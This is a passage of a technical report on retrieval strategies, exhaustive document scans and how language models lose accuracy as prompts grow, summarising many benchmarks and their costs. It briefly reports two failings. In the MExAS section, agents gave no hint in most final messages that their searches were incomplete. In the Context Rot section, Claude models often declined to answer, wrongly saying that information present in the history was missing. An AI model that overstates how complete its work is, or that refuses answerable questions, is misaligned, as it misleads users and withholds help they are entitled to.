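A system could save money by trying a cheap search first and calling the agent only when that search fails, but raw search scores are nearly useless for detecting failure. Abdallah and colleagues tested whether the top result's score predicts whether a relevant document is among the first ten. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful search has a higher top score than a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing would give 0.5. BM25 did best with 0.60, and Diver got 0.58 despite finding far more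 of the relevant documents.

### Searching in parallel with a small model

A loop is slow because its calls run one after another. A model can shorten it by sending several searches at once. Suppose the ten-call loop's nine rounds of results arrive in three rounds, each three times as large. With *s* = 10,000, *r* = 24,000 and *T* = 4, the model reads the same results, but total input falls from 460,000 tokens to 184,000. If the history is cached, this saves only about 6 cents on Fable, so the main benefit is time.

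Cognition, which makes the coding tools Devin and Windsurf, trained two small models to search for code. *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's agents often spent more than 60% of their first turn looking for relevant code. SWE-grep runs up to eight searches or file reads at a time and has four turns, including one for its answer, while ordinary search agents commonly take 10 to 20 turns. When Cognition raised the number of parallel searches from four to eight, the model needed four turns instead of six for the same performance.

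SWE-grep returns files and line numbers to a larger model, which does the programming. Cognition trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for picking the right files and lines. The reward penalised irrelevant code more than missing code, because irrelevant code did more harm to the larger model's work. Missing code did less harm, since the larger model can usually find it with a few more searches.

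Cognition reports that SWE-grep matched the leading coding models of October 2025 at finding code, in about a tenth of the time. On a sample of difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved as many with SWE-grep as without it, and finished sooner. These are Cognition's claims about its own product, and the main test used its private data. Part of the speed comes from Cerebras chips, on which SWE-grep-mini generates 2,800 tokens per second, 20 times as fast as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in Cognition's test.

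Dividing the work this way also saves money. If Luna ran the ten-call loop and Fable read only the 2,000 tokens Luna selected, the running example would cost about 5 cents per question instead of $1.10. But the small model may search badly, as gpt-oss did compared with Opus on BRIGHT. Parallel searches also can't build on one another. In the Harwell Mills example, a model couldn't search for "Corran loan" until the round after it learned the name Corran.

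Providers offer further discounts for work that isn't urgent. Anthropic takes 50% off requests that it can process in batches at a time of its choosing. A newer edition of OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists a 30% discount on eligible requests if the customer can wait two hours, and 40% for eight hours. These discounts suit a single long prompt better than a loop, which would have to wait for each of its ten calls.

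### Scoring only selected documents

A language model can also rerank documents by scoring them one by one, so the cost depends directly on how many it reads. In *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries*, Porat and Yom-Tov (2026) had DeepSeek V3 score a small selection of documents and trained a much simpler model to predict the remaining scores.

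For each question, BM25 produces a ranked list. DeepSeek scores 15 documents from different parts of it, and the simple model learns to predict those scores from embeddings and shared words. The system then finds the document on which the prediction and BM25 disagree most, has DeepSeek score it, and retrains the simple model. It repeats this until the budget runs out, then ranks everything by predicted score.

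The test used 50 topics from a standard collection of news and government documents. Each topic comes with a detailed description of what counts as relevant, which served as a long query. The measure is precision@10, the share of the first ten results that are relevant:

| Method, long queries | Precision@10 | Energy per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 0.243 | not listed |
| 50 scored documents | 0.412 | 215 kJ |
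| 100 scored documents | 0.459 | 430 kJ |
| DeepSeek scores every candidate | 0.526 | 12,900 kJ |

With 100 scored documents, the system reached 87% of full reranking's precision for 3.3% of the energy. The second 50 documents used as much energy as the first 50 but improved the results much less. The energy figure for full reranking is an estimate, since DeepSeek ran on someone else's servers. The size of the saving is plausible, though, because the figures for 50 documents, 100 documents and full reranking all come to 4.3 kJ per document if full reranking covers 3,000 documents. The saving is therefore the share of documents that DeepSeek doesn't score.

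For short queries, the extra computation made the results worse. When the query was only a topic's title, BM25 had a precision@10 of 0.353. Full reranking by DeepSeek lowered it to 0.108, and the budgeted system lowered it to 0.305 when it scored 100 documents.

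## What if the answer depends on every document?

Suppose someone wants to know how many of the 10,000 documents in the running example complain about a late refund. A short list of passages can't answer that, because a system has to judge every document. One way to do this is to run a cheap model over all of them. On ten test tasks, this method found about as many relevant documents as the best search agent, at less than a tenth of the cost, but more than half of what it returned was counted as wrong. Questions that require comparing documents with one another are even harder.

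### Why a short list fails

"Which bank lent money to Corran Ltd?" can be answered from one document, but "Which firms borrowed from Northgate Bank?" requires every loan record that names the bank. "What was the average loan?" requires the same records and some arithmetic. "Which records contradict each other?" requires comparing records that may not match any search term.

If 500 of the 10,000 documents are relevant, a search that returns 20 has a recall of at most 4%. Returning 500 would still miss some, because some irrelevant documents will rank above relevant ones, and nobody knows in advance that 500 are relevant. When a question asks for an average or an extreme, no single document even resembles the answer. *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking which profession in a collection of 2,000 CVs has the most experience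 on average. About 43% of the paper's questions need more than 20 CVs, but the systems tested retrieved 20 at a time. The best existing method scored 1.51 out of 100, though with a small model from 2024.

A plausible count is weak evidence that a system found the right documents. In *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested systems on counting questions about research papers, again mostly using an old, small model. Standard RAG retrieved less than 1% of the evidence passages, and its counts were off by an average of 53% of the true number. The researchers' own system filters the passages repeatedly and can undo a filter that removed too much. It retrieved 21% of the evidence, but its counts were off by 86%. Most of the true answers were five or fewer, so a system could come close by guessing a small number.

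### Corpus task complexity

In *No More Free Lunch*, Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026) propose classifying such questions by corpus task complexity, which is how fast the number of small judgements needed to answer a question grows with the number of documents, *N*. Examples of these judgements are "Does this document contain the answer?" and "Do these two claims contradict each other?" The measure assumes that every judgement is correct and that the best available procedure is used.

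With 100 documents, finding a fact takes at most 100 judgements, one per document. Finding every contradiction takes 4,950, because each of the 100 documents has 99 possible partners and each pair needs checking only once. The difference grows quickly:

| Task | Judgements | 100 documents | 10,000 documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find one fact, or count documents in fixed categories | *N* | 100 | 10,000 |
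| Find the documents on the rarest of *M* topics | up to *NM* | 2,000 (20 topics) | 20 million (2,000 topics) |
| Find every contradicting pair | *N*(*N* − 1)/2 | 4,950 | 49,995,000 |
| Find every group of three that meets a condition | *N*(*N* − 1)(*N* − 2)/6 | 161,700 | about 167 billion |

Questions with several steps can still be linear, meaning that the work grows in proportion to *N*. The Harwell Mills question takes one pass to find the buyer and another to find the loan, for a total of 20,000 judgements in the running example.

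These are worst cases, and a corpus may allow shortcuts. If the 10,000 documents are divided equally among 100 subjects, and only documents on the same subject can contradict each other, 495,000 comparisons are enough. Singhal and colleagues allow for this, and they classify tasks by the best procedure they could find, without proving that no better one exists. At least one of their harder tasks is easy for ordinary software. The task is to find pairs of word lists that share a sequence of words, and a program could index all the sequences in one pass and look for repeats. The classification is more informative for comparisons that require understanding the text.

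### Twenty-two tasks for a small model

Singhal and colleagues assembled CTC-Bench, a set of 22 tasks, to test whether complexity predicts difficulty. Twelve are linear, including fact retrieval, counting labels and spotting sentences missing from a copy of a text. The other ten include matching questions to documents, grouping abstracts by topic and restoring the order of shuffled passages. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on each task, with inputs of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens.

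In the contradiction task, the model has to find three contradicting pairs among claims from medical abstracts. An input of 2,000 tokens holds about 56 claims, and one of 32,000 tokens holds about 762. That is about 14 times as many claims, but the number of possible pairs grows 188-fold, from 1,540 to 289,941.

Between the shortest and longest inputs, the average score fell from 0.910 to 0.788 on the linear tasks and from 0.851 to 0.511 on the harder ones. Unfamiliarity can't explain the difference, since each copy was trained on its own task at every length.

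Block-sparse attention, the shortcut BlockSearch uses, did almost no harm on the linear tasks. On the harder ones, it lowered the average score by 26.9% at 2,000 tokens and by 65.9% at 32,000. The likely reason is that the model processes each claim without seeing the others and has to do all the comparing at the end.

Singhal and colleagues also compared four pairs of tasks, each pair requiring the same type of judgement. For example, finding the one claim that contradicts a given claim is linear and finding all contradicting pairs is quadratic, but both depend on recognising a contradiction. With block-sparse attention, the harder task in each pair fell further behind as the input grew. Inputs longer than those in the training data also hurt performance more on the harder tasks. In a selection of ten tasks, models with full attention at 128,000 tokens kept 28% to 100% of their 32,000-token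 score on linear tasks and 4% to 14% on harder ones.

These results come mostly from one small model without tools, on inputs much shorter than the running example. But a far larger model also failed at comparing entries within a single prompt. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) asked GPT-5 about pairs of entries in a 32,000-token text, and it scored 0.1 out of 100. They then kept the text outside the prompt and let GPT-5 write programs that called language models on pieces of it. The score rose to 58–76, depending on how many levels of calls they allowed, and the cost per question rose from 16 cents to 33–39 cents. Programs help a lot when a model can label each entry separately, because software can compare millions of labels at almost no cost. They help less when each comparison requires reading both texts.

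Even counting, a linear task, is difficult within one long prompt. In *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of questions about the distribution of labels in a text, most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. Models had more trouble identifying which items mattered and combining the results than labelling individual items. DeepSeek-R1 often tried to label every item in its reasoning, and 56% of a sample of its attempts contained no answer. A program that calls a model on each item and adds up the results itself avoids that problem.

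### MExAS: ten searches for every relevant document

In MExAS, the benchmark where agents must find every document that meets a condition, all ten tasks are linear because a model can judge each document without reading the others. Zhang and colleagues built the tasks from existing labelled datasets and kept the relevant documents to around 5% of each corpus. They ran GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. In the main test, each agent did every task ten times, each time on a random half of the corpus.

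The table gives average recall, in per cent, for two of the agents and for an exhaustive scan with GPT-6 Luna. The scan ran once, on half of each corpus.

| Corpus | Documents in full corpus | What to find | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Scan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statements, each with a passage | 290,956 | Statements their passage contradicts | 20.3 | 75.4 | 81.8 |
| Claims with Wikipedia articles | 7,248 | Claims the articles don't support | 72.6 | 87.9 | 72.3 |
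| Claims with Wikipedia text and tables | 50,505 | Claims the evidence refutes | 55.3 | 85.8 | 83.6 |
| Programming problems with solutions | 6,109 | Solutions with errors | 65.1 | 95.6 | 78.7 |
| Court decisions citing an earlier case | 50,579 | Wrong summaries of the cited ruling | 24.0 | 34.2 | 56.0 |
| Court passages with a citation removed | 60,139 | Passages that cited a given case | 51.7 | 77.2 | 80.1 |
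| Contract clauses | 8,306 | Clauses of a given type | 91.0 | 90.7 | 91.7 |
| Clinical trial reports | 8,162 | Treatments that lowered an outcome | 78.0 | 97.2 | 94.4 |
| Clinical notes | 4,676 | Notes with a medical error | 95.5 | 96.7 | 95.6 |
| Medical papers | 7,108 | Papers reporting a given side effect | 74.6 | 78.1 | 73.8 |

All the systems did well on contract clauses and clinical notes. Those two corpora have fewer than 700,000 tokens each, so an agent can read all or most of the text.

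When the corpus grew from a tenth of its full size to the whole, average recall fell by more than 30 points for both OpenAI agents but by only 3 points for Opus, from 84.2% to 81.2%. Precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, changed little for any of the agents.

The OpenAI agents lost recall because they read very little. In one run on all 290,956 statements, Sol printed 295 of them and wrote rules that looked for negations, conflicting numbers and incompatible actions. It then refined the rules by checking samples of the matches. About 99% of the documents never appeared in its prompts, and it found only 18% of the contradictions. On the programming task, Sol ran the solutions on each problem's sample inputs. In one run, 221 of the 305 faulty solutions passed every sample test, and Sol missed 197 of those.

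In 184 of 200 runs, the OpenAI agents gave no hint in their final messages that the search might be incomplete. Opus admitted possible gaps in 72 of its 100 runs and mentioned some limitation of its method in another 27.

Opus used copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, for most of the reading, typically starting more than 50 per run. Coordinating the copies also caused errors. In one run, the Haiku copies marked 5,161 statements as uncertain. Opus checked 30 of these and then added all 5,161 to its answer, which helped lower precision to 55%. On the task with clinical notes, Opus prompted the copies to expect errors in about half the notes, although fewer than 4% had one.

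### The scan's results and price

In the exhaustive scan, GPT-6 Luna received documents in batches of 20, or fewer if 20 would exceed 60,000 tokens, and returned the identifiers of the relevant ones. Scanning all 246,892 documents in the ten half-corpora took 12,687 calls.

The costs below are totals for doing all ten tasks once, on half of each corpus:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost | New tokens relative to corpus |
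| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scan with GPT-6 Luna | 43.5% | 80.8% | 54.5% | $29 | 1.61 times |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.9% | 62.8% | 56.4% | $36 | 0.06 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0% | 69.6% | 61.0% | $173 | 0.08 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.9% | 81.9% | 64.4% | $317 | 2.56 times |

The scan came within about a point of Opus on recall but had the lowest F1, because it returned more wrong documents. The scan cost less than Sol on eight of the ten tasks, even though Sol read only a small part of most corpora. This is because Luna's tokens are very cheap, while Sol's growing history was billed repeatedly.

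The comparison has two weaknesses. The agents' figures are averages over 100 runs, but the scan ran once on each of the ten tasks, so its scores on single tasks could be off by several points. The scan also used Luna, a much weaker model than the agents used, so its low precision may be due more to the model than to the method. The same tokens would have cost about $2,300 at the prices of Claude Fable 5.2, which are 80 times Luna's.

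Scanning short documents is less efficient because every batch also uses tokens for instructions and reasoning. The statements average about 53 tokens, and the scan used 3.7 times as many tokens as their corpus contains. For trial reports of more than 6,000 tokens, the scan used only 6% more tokens than the corpus contains. The contract clauses are close in length to the documents in the running example, and scanning 4,153 of them cost 34 cents. At that rate, scanning all 10,000 documents in the example would cost about 80 cents per question.

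### When is a scan worth its price?

A scan is a good choice when missing a document would be a serious mistake and the condition depends on meaning rather than on particular words. The scan's advantage over Sol was largest on the contradicted statements and the wrong summaries of rulings, where the search rules failed most often. A lawyer who must find every contract with a certain obligation can accept some false alarms, since checking a flagged clause takes far less time than reading the whole collection.

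A stronger model can do some of that checking. Suppose the scan flags 925 of the 10,000 documents. Reading those with Fable would cost about 74 cents for the input, so the two steps together would cost around $1.60. Zhang and colleagues suggest this combination but didn't test it. Fable can remove documents that Luna flagged wrongly, but it can't recover any that Luna missed.

When the user wants only a percentage, a random sample is cheaper than a full scan. If 5% of the documents are relevant, reading 1,000 chosen at random gives an estimate with a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, for a tenth of the price. A sample doesn't help if the user needs to find the rare documents themselves.

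When there are many questions about the same corpus, it can be cheaper to read every document once and store the facts in a database. In *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (2025), a system of this kind found 75% to 91% of the expected answers when it had the right list of fields to extract. In one test where it had to work out the fields itself, it found 23%. Answering a later question about something the database leaves out requires reading the documents again.

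Comparing documents is much more expensive. Checking every pair in the running example separately would take 50 million prompts of at least 200 tokens, or about $1,000 of input even with Luna. A developer could instead divide the corpus into 200 groups of 50 and put each pair of groups in one prompt. That takes 19,900 prompts of 10,000 tokens and costs about $20. But the model then has to check 4,950 pairs of documents in each prompt, and this kind of work gets less reliable as the prompt grows.

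### The errors that remain

Even a system that reads every document produces many false alarms when relevant documents are rare. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the relevant documents and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On a test set of 50 relevant and 50 irrelevant documents, it flags 45 correctly and two or three wrongly, so its precision is about 95%. In a corpus with 500 relevant documents and 9,500 irrelevant ones, it flags 450 correctly and 475 wrongly, and precision falls to 49%. This helps explain why the agents in MExAS did well on small, balanced samples but far worse on large corpora.

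The same errors distort counts. In this example the model reports 925 relevant documents when there are 500. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that false alarms dominate the error when the thing being counted is rare. If *p* is the share of documents that the model flags, *r* its recall and *f* the share of irrelevant documents it flags, the corrected share is

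(*p* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Here that gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05, or 500 documents. The correction adjusts the count but doesn't identify which documents were mislabeled, and it depends heavily on *f*. If the true value of *f* is 4% and the developer assumes 5%, the corrected count is 388 instead of 500.

Developers therefore need people to label a random sample of the same corpus. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) did this for 17.7 million tweets that a language model had labeled as antagonism, criticism or neither. The researchers used the differences between the human and model labels to correct each political camp's totals separately, in case the model made different mistakes with different camps.

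A scan also misses some of the relevant documents it reads. In MExAS, Luna missed about 19% of them overall and 44% of the wrong summaries of rulings. Some apparent false alarms, however, may be correct. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6.2 Sol review 1,000 documents that the agents had returned but the datasets labeled irrelevant, and it judged the label wrong in 58.5% of cases. The share ranged from 0% for passages with removed citations to 95% for claims with Wikipedia articles. The agents' real precision is therefore probably higher than the table shows, but the review didn't cover the scan.

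Counting things instead of documents adds another step. If 30 complaints describe the same failed delivery, a perfect scan still returns 30 documents, and the system has to compare them to detect that they concern one event.

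## Why do models overlook evidence that is in the prompt?

Leading models usually find a distinctive sentence in a long prompt. They do worse when the sentence shares no words with the question, or when other passages contain competing answers. Researchers disagree about whether length alone also hurts performance. In their experiments, adding unrelated text had little effect on how well models looked up facts but lowered their scores on problems that require reasoning. Developers can often get better answers by giving the model fewer passages and resolving conflicts between them first.

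### Evidence in the middle

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) made the problem widely known, with prompts that are tiny by today's standards. The researchers took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and gave language models 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages with each one. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The others were distractors, the closest matches a search engine could find that didn't contain the answer. Each passage had at most 100 tokens, much like the documents in the running example, and a prompt with 20 of them had about 3,000 tokens. The researchers then moved the passage with the answer to different positions.

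The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 20 passages. For comparison, it also shows how the models did with no passages, when they had to answer from memory, and with the right passage alone:

| Model | No passages | Right passage 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Right passage alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
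| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell 22 points when the right passage moved from first place to tenth, leaving it slightly below its score with no passages at all. Claude-1.3 was much less sensitive to position. But wherever the right passage was, Claude-1.3 scored at least 16 points lower than when it was given that passage alone, so the other passages still hurt its performance.

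The prompts listed the distractors in order of relevance, which might have led the models to favor passages near the top. The researchers therefore shuffled the distractors and stated in the prompt that the order was random, but accuracy still dipped when the answer was in the middle. The dip also remained when they replaced the distractors with random passages, although all the scores went up.

A second test required no understanding of language. The prompt listed up to 300 pairs of random strings, and the model had to return the partner of a given string. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect. With 300 pairs, a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a longer context window scored 45.6% when the right pair was at the worst position in the list. It scored 100% when the prompt gave the string before the list as well as after it. Without the earlier copy, a model that reads from left to right processes the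 whole list before it reaches the string it has to match. Putting the question both before and after the Wikipedia passages made little difference, because recognising the evidence there takes more than matching a string.

Training can make models less likely to overlook information in the middle of a prompt. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) suggests that models neglect the middle because their training rarely shows them that important information can be anywhere. The paper reports training a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about prompts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, with each answer in one or more short segments of the text. The trained model missed much less information in the middle.

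Later studies found other patterns. *HELMET* (2024) tested models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that they generally did best with evidence near the end. In long prompts, they often did better with evidence in the middle than at the start. Developers therefore can't assume that one position is safest for every model.

### Questions that share no words with the evidence

Many tests of long prompts hide a sentence in unrelated text and include a question that uses nearly the same words. A model can pass by matching words, as grep does. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NOLIMA*, removed this shortcut. In one example, the hidden sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. To answer, the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki.

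NoLiMa tested 13 models advertised as handling at least 128,000 tokens. With 32,000 tokens of text, 11 of the 13 scored less than half of what they had scored on short prompts. GPT-4o, one of the exceptions, still fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

Attention dilution is one possible explanation. An exact match between two words, such as "Helsinki" and "Helsinki", tends to produce a high attention score, while a connection that requires outside knowledge probably produces a lower one. Evidence with a lower score loses its share of attention sooner as other text is added to the prompt.

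Newer models do better. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored about 80% at 32,000 tokens when Modarressi and colleagues added it to their results. The leading models of 2026 can handle far more than the 20 passages that GPT-3.5-Turbo had trouble with. The GPT and Claude agents in MExAS sorted samples of 100 documents accurately, and Gemini 3 Flash did well with 500 documents in its prompt, but not with 10,000.

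Small models still have trouble with this kind of question. According to *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the open model Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% on NoLiMa with 4,000 tokens and 17.2% with 32,000. On a more ordinary question-answering test, its score fell only from 86.4% to 77.0% over the same range. The paper's remedy, which changes how the model represents token positions, raised the NoLiMa score by 20 points at 4,000 tokens but by only 12 at 32,000.

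### Chroma's report on context rot

"Context rot" is the fall in a model's accuracy as its input grows. The term spread with Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a report on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma sells a database for embedding search, so it has an interest in showing that long prompts work badly, but it published its code.

In the main experiments, researchers hid a sentence in essays or scientific papers and asked models a question it answered, such as "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" They wrote eight versions of the answer, some worded more like the question than others, and tested each at eight prompt lengths and 11 positions. On short prompts, the better models found even the versions worded least like the question. As the prompt grew, accuracy fell faster on those versions than on the others. The position of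 the sentence made no notable difference in this test.

Chroma then added distractors, such as the best advice from a college professor or the worst advice from the classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Some distractors lowered accuracy more than others, and these differences grew as the prompt got longer.

All 18 models did better when the researchers had shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text than when the text was coherent. This is hard to explain, since one might expect a stray sentence about a classmate to stand out more in an orderly essay. Chroma suggests that the structure of a text may affect how attention works, but did not investigate the mechanism.

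Another, more realistic test drew 306 questions from LongMemEval, the benchmark of chat histories that Sen and colleagues also used. Each model answered once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version, including models that could reason at length before answering. The gap was largest for the Claude models, partly because they often declined to answer. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 said the history did not give the dates when the user attended a gardening workshop and planted some tomatoes, although it did.

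### Does length do harm by itself?

Adding a page to a prompt adds both length and content, and the tests so far can't fully separate their effects. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming into the evidence and the question, then put the evidence at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of other text in between.

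To check that the models could find the evidence, the researchers asked them to copy out the problem word for word in a separate run. With essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy in solving them was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

To test whether the essays had distracted the model, Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces, but accuracy still fell. One problem stated that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. After 25,000 spaces, a model correctly calculated that x2 equals 100, but then concluded that it couldn't find x3 because x2 was unknown.

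In the last version, they hid the filler from the model's attention altogether. The model could attend only to the evidence and the question, but it numbered the tokens as if the filler were still there, so the two remained 30,000 positions apart. The table gives the percentage of problems solved and the change in points:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler | Change with 30,000 hidden tokens | Mistral 7B, no filler | Change with 30,000 hidden tokens |
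| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −34.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −15.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.8 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −11.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 57.3 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −7.9 |

Attention dilution can't cause these losses, because masked tokens add nothing to the softmax denominator. Du and colleagues conclude that prompt length alone hurts a model's ability to solve problems.

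Larger commercial models were much less sensitive, at least to spaces. With 30,000 spaces in the prompt, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added up the numbers perfectly. On school mathematics, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points and Gemini gained 6.2. The paper's results for Claude are identical on two unrelated tasks, which suggests an error. The researchers could not hide text from these models' attention, because that requires access to a model's internals.

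### Length or competition?

A year later, Yinuo Liu, who was not involved in *Lost in the Middle*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026). Liu gave small open models a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", surrounded by other text, and asked for the code. Each comparison kept the length of the surrounding text fixed and varied its content. This filler was either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or competing (similar statements about the codes of other things, drawn from a list of 51 nouns).

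With neutral filler, four of the five models kept an accuracy between 0.97 and 1.00, three of them at up to 4,000 tokens and Qwen2.5-1.5B at up to 32,000. With competing filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was 0.11 to 0.21 at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Because of the softmax function, a single competing document can take a large share of attention away from the evidence. In the earlier example of attention dilution, the evidence received 80% of the attention among 100 documents. Adding one rival with the same score as the evidence reduces this to 45%, as would adding about 400 more irrelevant documents.

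Liu also measured the share of attention that the evidence received in each of 126,473 trials, using the eight attention heads that focused on it most in a short prompt. The logarithm of this share explained 35 to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the prompt's length explained 2 to 8%. Qwen2.5-1.5B performed well until the evidence's share fell to about 0.35, below which its performance dropped steeply.

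### Fifty codes for the same river

The low accuracy with competing filler comes mostly from contradictions. Because the nouns were drawn at random, some of the filler gave the river a different code. A 32,000-token prompt contained about 50 such statements on average. Liu describes no way to tell which code is correct, so even a perfect reader would have trouble choosing.

A reader who thought all 51 or so codes equally likely would give the right one a probability of about 1 in 51. Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse, typically giving it about 1/117 of the probability it had in a short prompt. But by this rough calculation, most of the drop would occur even if the model had overlooked nothing and was only undecided among the codes.

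In some prompts of up to 2,000 tokens, the competing filler contained no rival code for the river. Accuracy on these prompts was 0.97 to 1.00, about as good as with neutral text. When there was at least one rival code, accuracy was 0.25 to 0.52. Similar wording alone therefore did very little harm in short prompts. Every prompt of 4,000 tokens or more had at least one rival code, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of similar wording in longer prompts.

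The attention results also have limits. In prompts without a rival code, attention explained only 2 to 10% of the variation. The main analysis covered only 512 to 2,048 tokens, so length was unlikely to explain much either. Attention was still a far better predictor than length between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, but Liu had results from only two models for that range. Since Liu did not change the attention directly, the experiment doesn't prove that low attention causes the errors.

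The BlockSearch experiment, which used real web passages instead of invented codes, supports the competition account more strongly. In that experiment, near misses seemed to cause most of Gemini 3 Flash's decline as the corpus grew.

### Why hidden text may be a poor control

Liu found that Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.96 to 0.99 when 32,000 tokens of neutral filler were visible to it and 0.48 to 0.54 when they were hidden. If hiding the filler only removed distractions, the scores should not have fallen.

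The hiding itself must therefore do harm. During training, a model often sees two sentences 30,000 positions apart, but never with an empty gap between them. Liu argues that the losses Du and colleagues measured may come from this unfamiliar gap, so they can't be used to measure how much a long prompt hurts performance.

Blank spaces may not be neutral either. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler and 36.0% with 4,096 tokens of spaces. With 4,096 tokens of neutral text it scored 57.5%, and with the same text hidden, 53.9%. Long runs of spaces are rare in ordinary documents and seem to disrupt the model's answers more than words do.

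These objections don't apply to the first experiment by Du and colleagues, in which Llama could attend to 30,000 tokens of ordinary essays. The essays contained no competing answers, and Llama could copy the problems almost perfectly, but it still solved far fewer of them than it did without the essays. Liu's main task only requires copying a number, and the general-knowledge test with visible neutral text used at most about 4,000 tokens. Liu accepts that length may still harm reasoning.

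The two sets of results are consistent if long prompts interfere more with using evidence than with finding it. That would also fit the tests by Singhal and colleagues, where scores fell faster with length on tasks that required many comparisons. But Liu's models had at most 3 billion parameters, except for a 7-billion-parameter model in the repeat of the hidden-text test, and Du and colleagues' results for GPT-4o and Gemini suggest that the effect on reasoning is smaller in large models. Nobody has yet run both experiments on a leading model of 2026.

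### How many passages to pass on

A prompt with more retrieved passages is more likely to contain the evidence, but it also contains more distractors. At first the added evidence matters more. Passages further down the ranked list add little new evidence, and answer quality can level off or fall.

Accuracy levelled off early in 2023 tests by Liu, Lin and colleagues. When they gave the models 50 search results instead of 20, more of the prompts contained the answer, but accuracy improved by only about 1.5% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1% for Claude-1.3.

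Yu, Xu and Akkiraju (2024), in *In Defense of RAG in the Era of Long-Context Language Models*, found a peak followed by a decline. They used questions about texts of roughly 150,000 words, which they divided into passages of 128 tokens. An embedding search picked the best passages for each question, and Llama 3.1 70B answered. The open questions are scored by F1, which here measures how many words the answer shares with a reference answer:

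| Text in the prompt | Tokens | Open questions (F1) | Multiple choice (% correct) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 passages | 16,000 | 44.4 | 84.7 |
| 192 passages | 24,000 | 45.5 | 88.7 |
| 384 passages | 48,000 | 47.3 | 85.6 |
| No search, long text | 117,000 | 34.3 | 71.6 |

The last row is not a fair test of reading everything, because texts of this length have nearly 200,000 tokens, more than Llama's context window can hold, so the model can't have seen the full texts. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had room for them, scored 43.1 and 85.6%, much closer to the results with search, though it is a different model. The drop in multiple-choice accuracy between 192 and 384 passages is better evidence that extra passages can hurt, since only the number of passages changed.

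The best amount depended on the model. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did best with 16,000 tokens on both kinds of question, and the 70B model with 32,000 to 48,000. Yu and colleagues think larger models are better at ignoring irrelevant passages. *U-NIAH* (2025) also found that extra passages harmed smaller models more than larger ones.

The effect of adding passages also depends on the search engine. In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (2024), adding passages from a stronger search engine first improved answers and then made them worse. With BM25, answers mostly kept improving or declined only slightly. This is probably because a better search engine finds most of the evidence early, and the wrong passages it returns look more like the evidence.

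In the running example, 16,000 to 48,000 tokens would be 160 to 480 documents. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle more tokens, so the figures are only a starting point. A developer can take a few hundred questions with known answers, test them with 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 passages in the prompt, and keep the smallest number that gives nearly the best score. Smaller prompts are also cheaper. At Claude Fable 5.2's price, 16,000 tokens cost 13 cents and 48,000 cost 38 cents.

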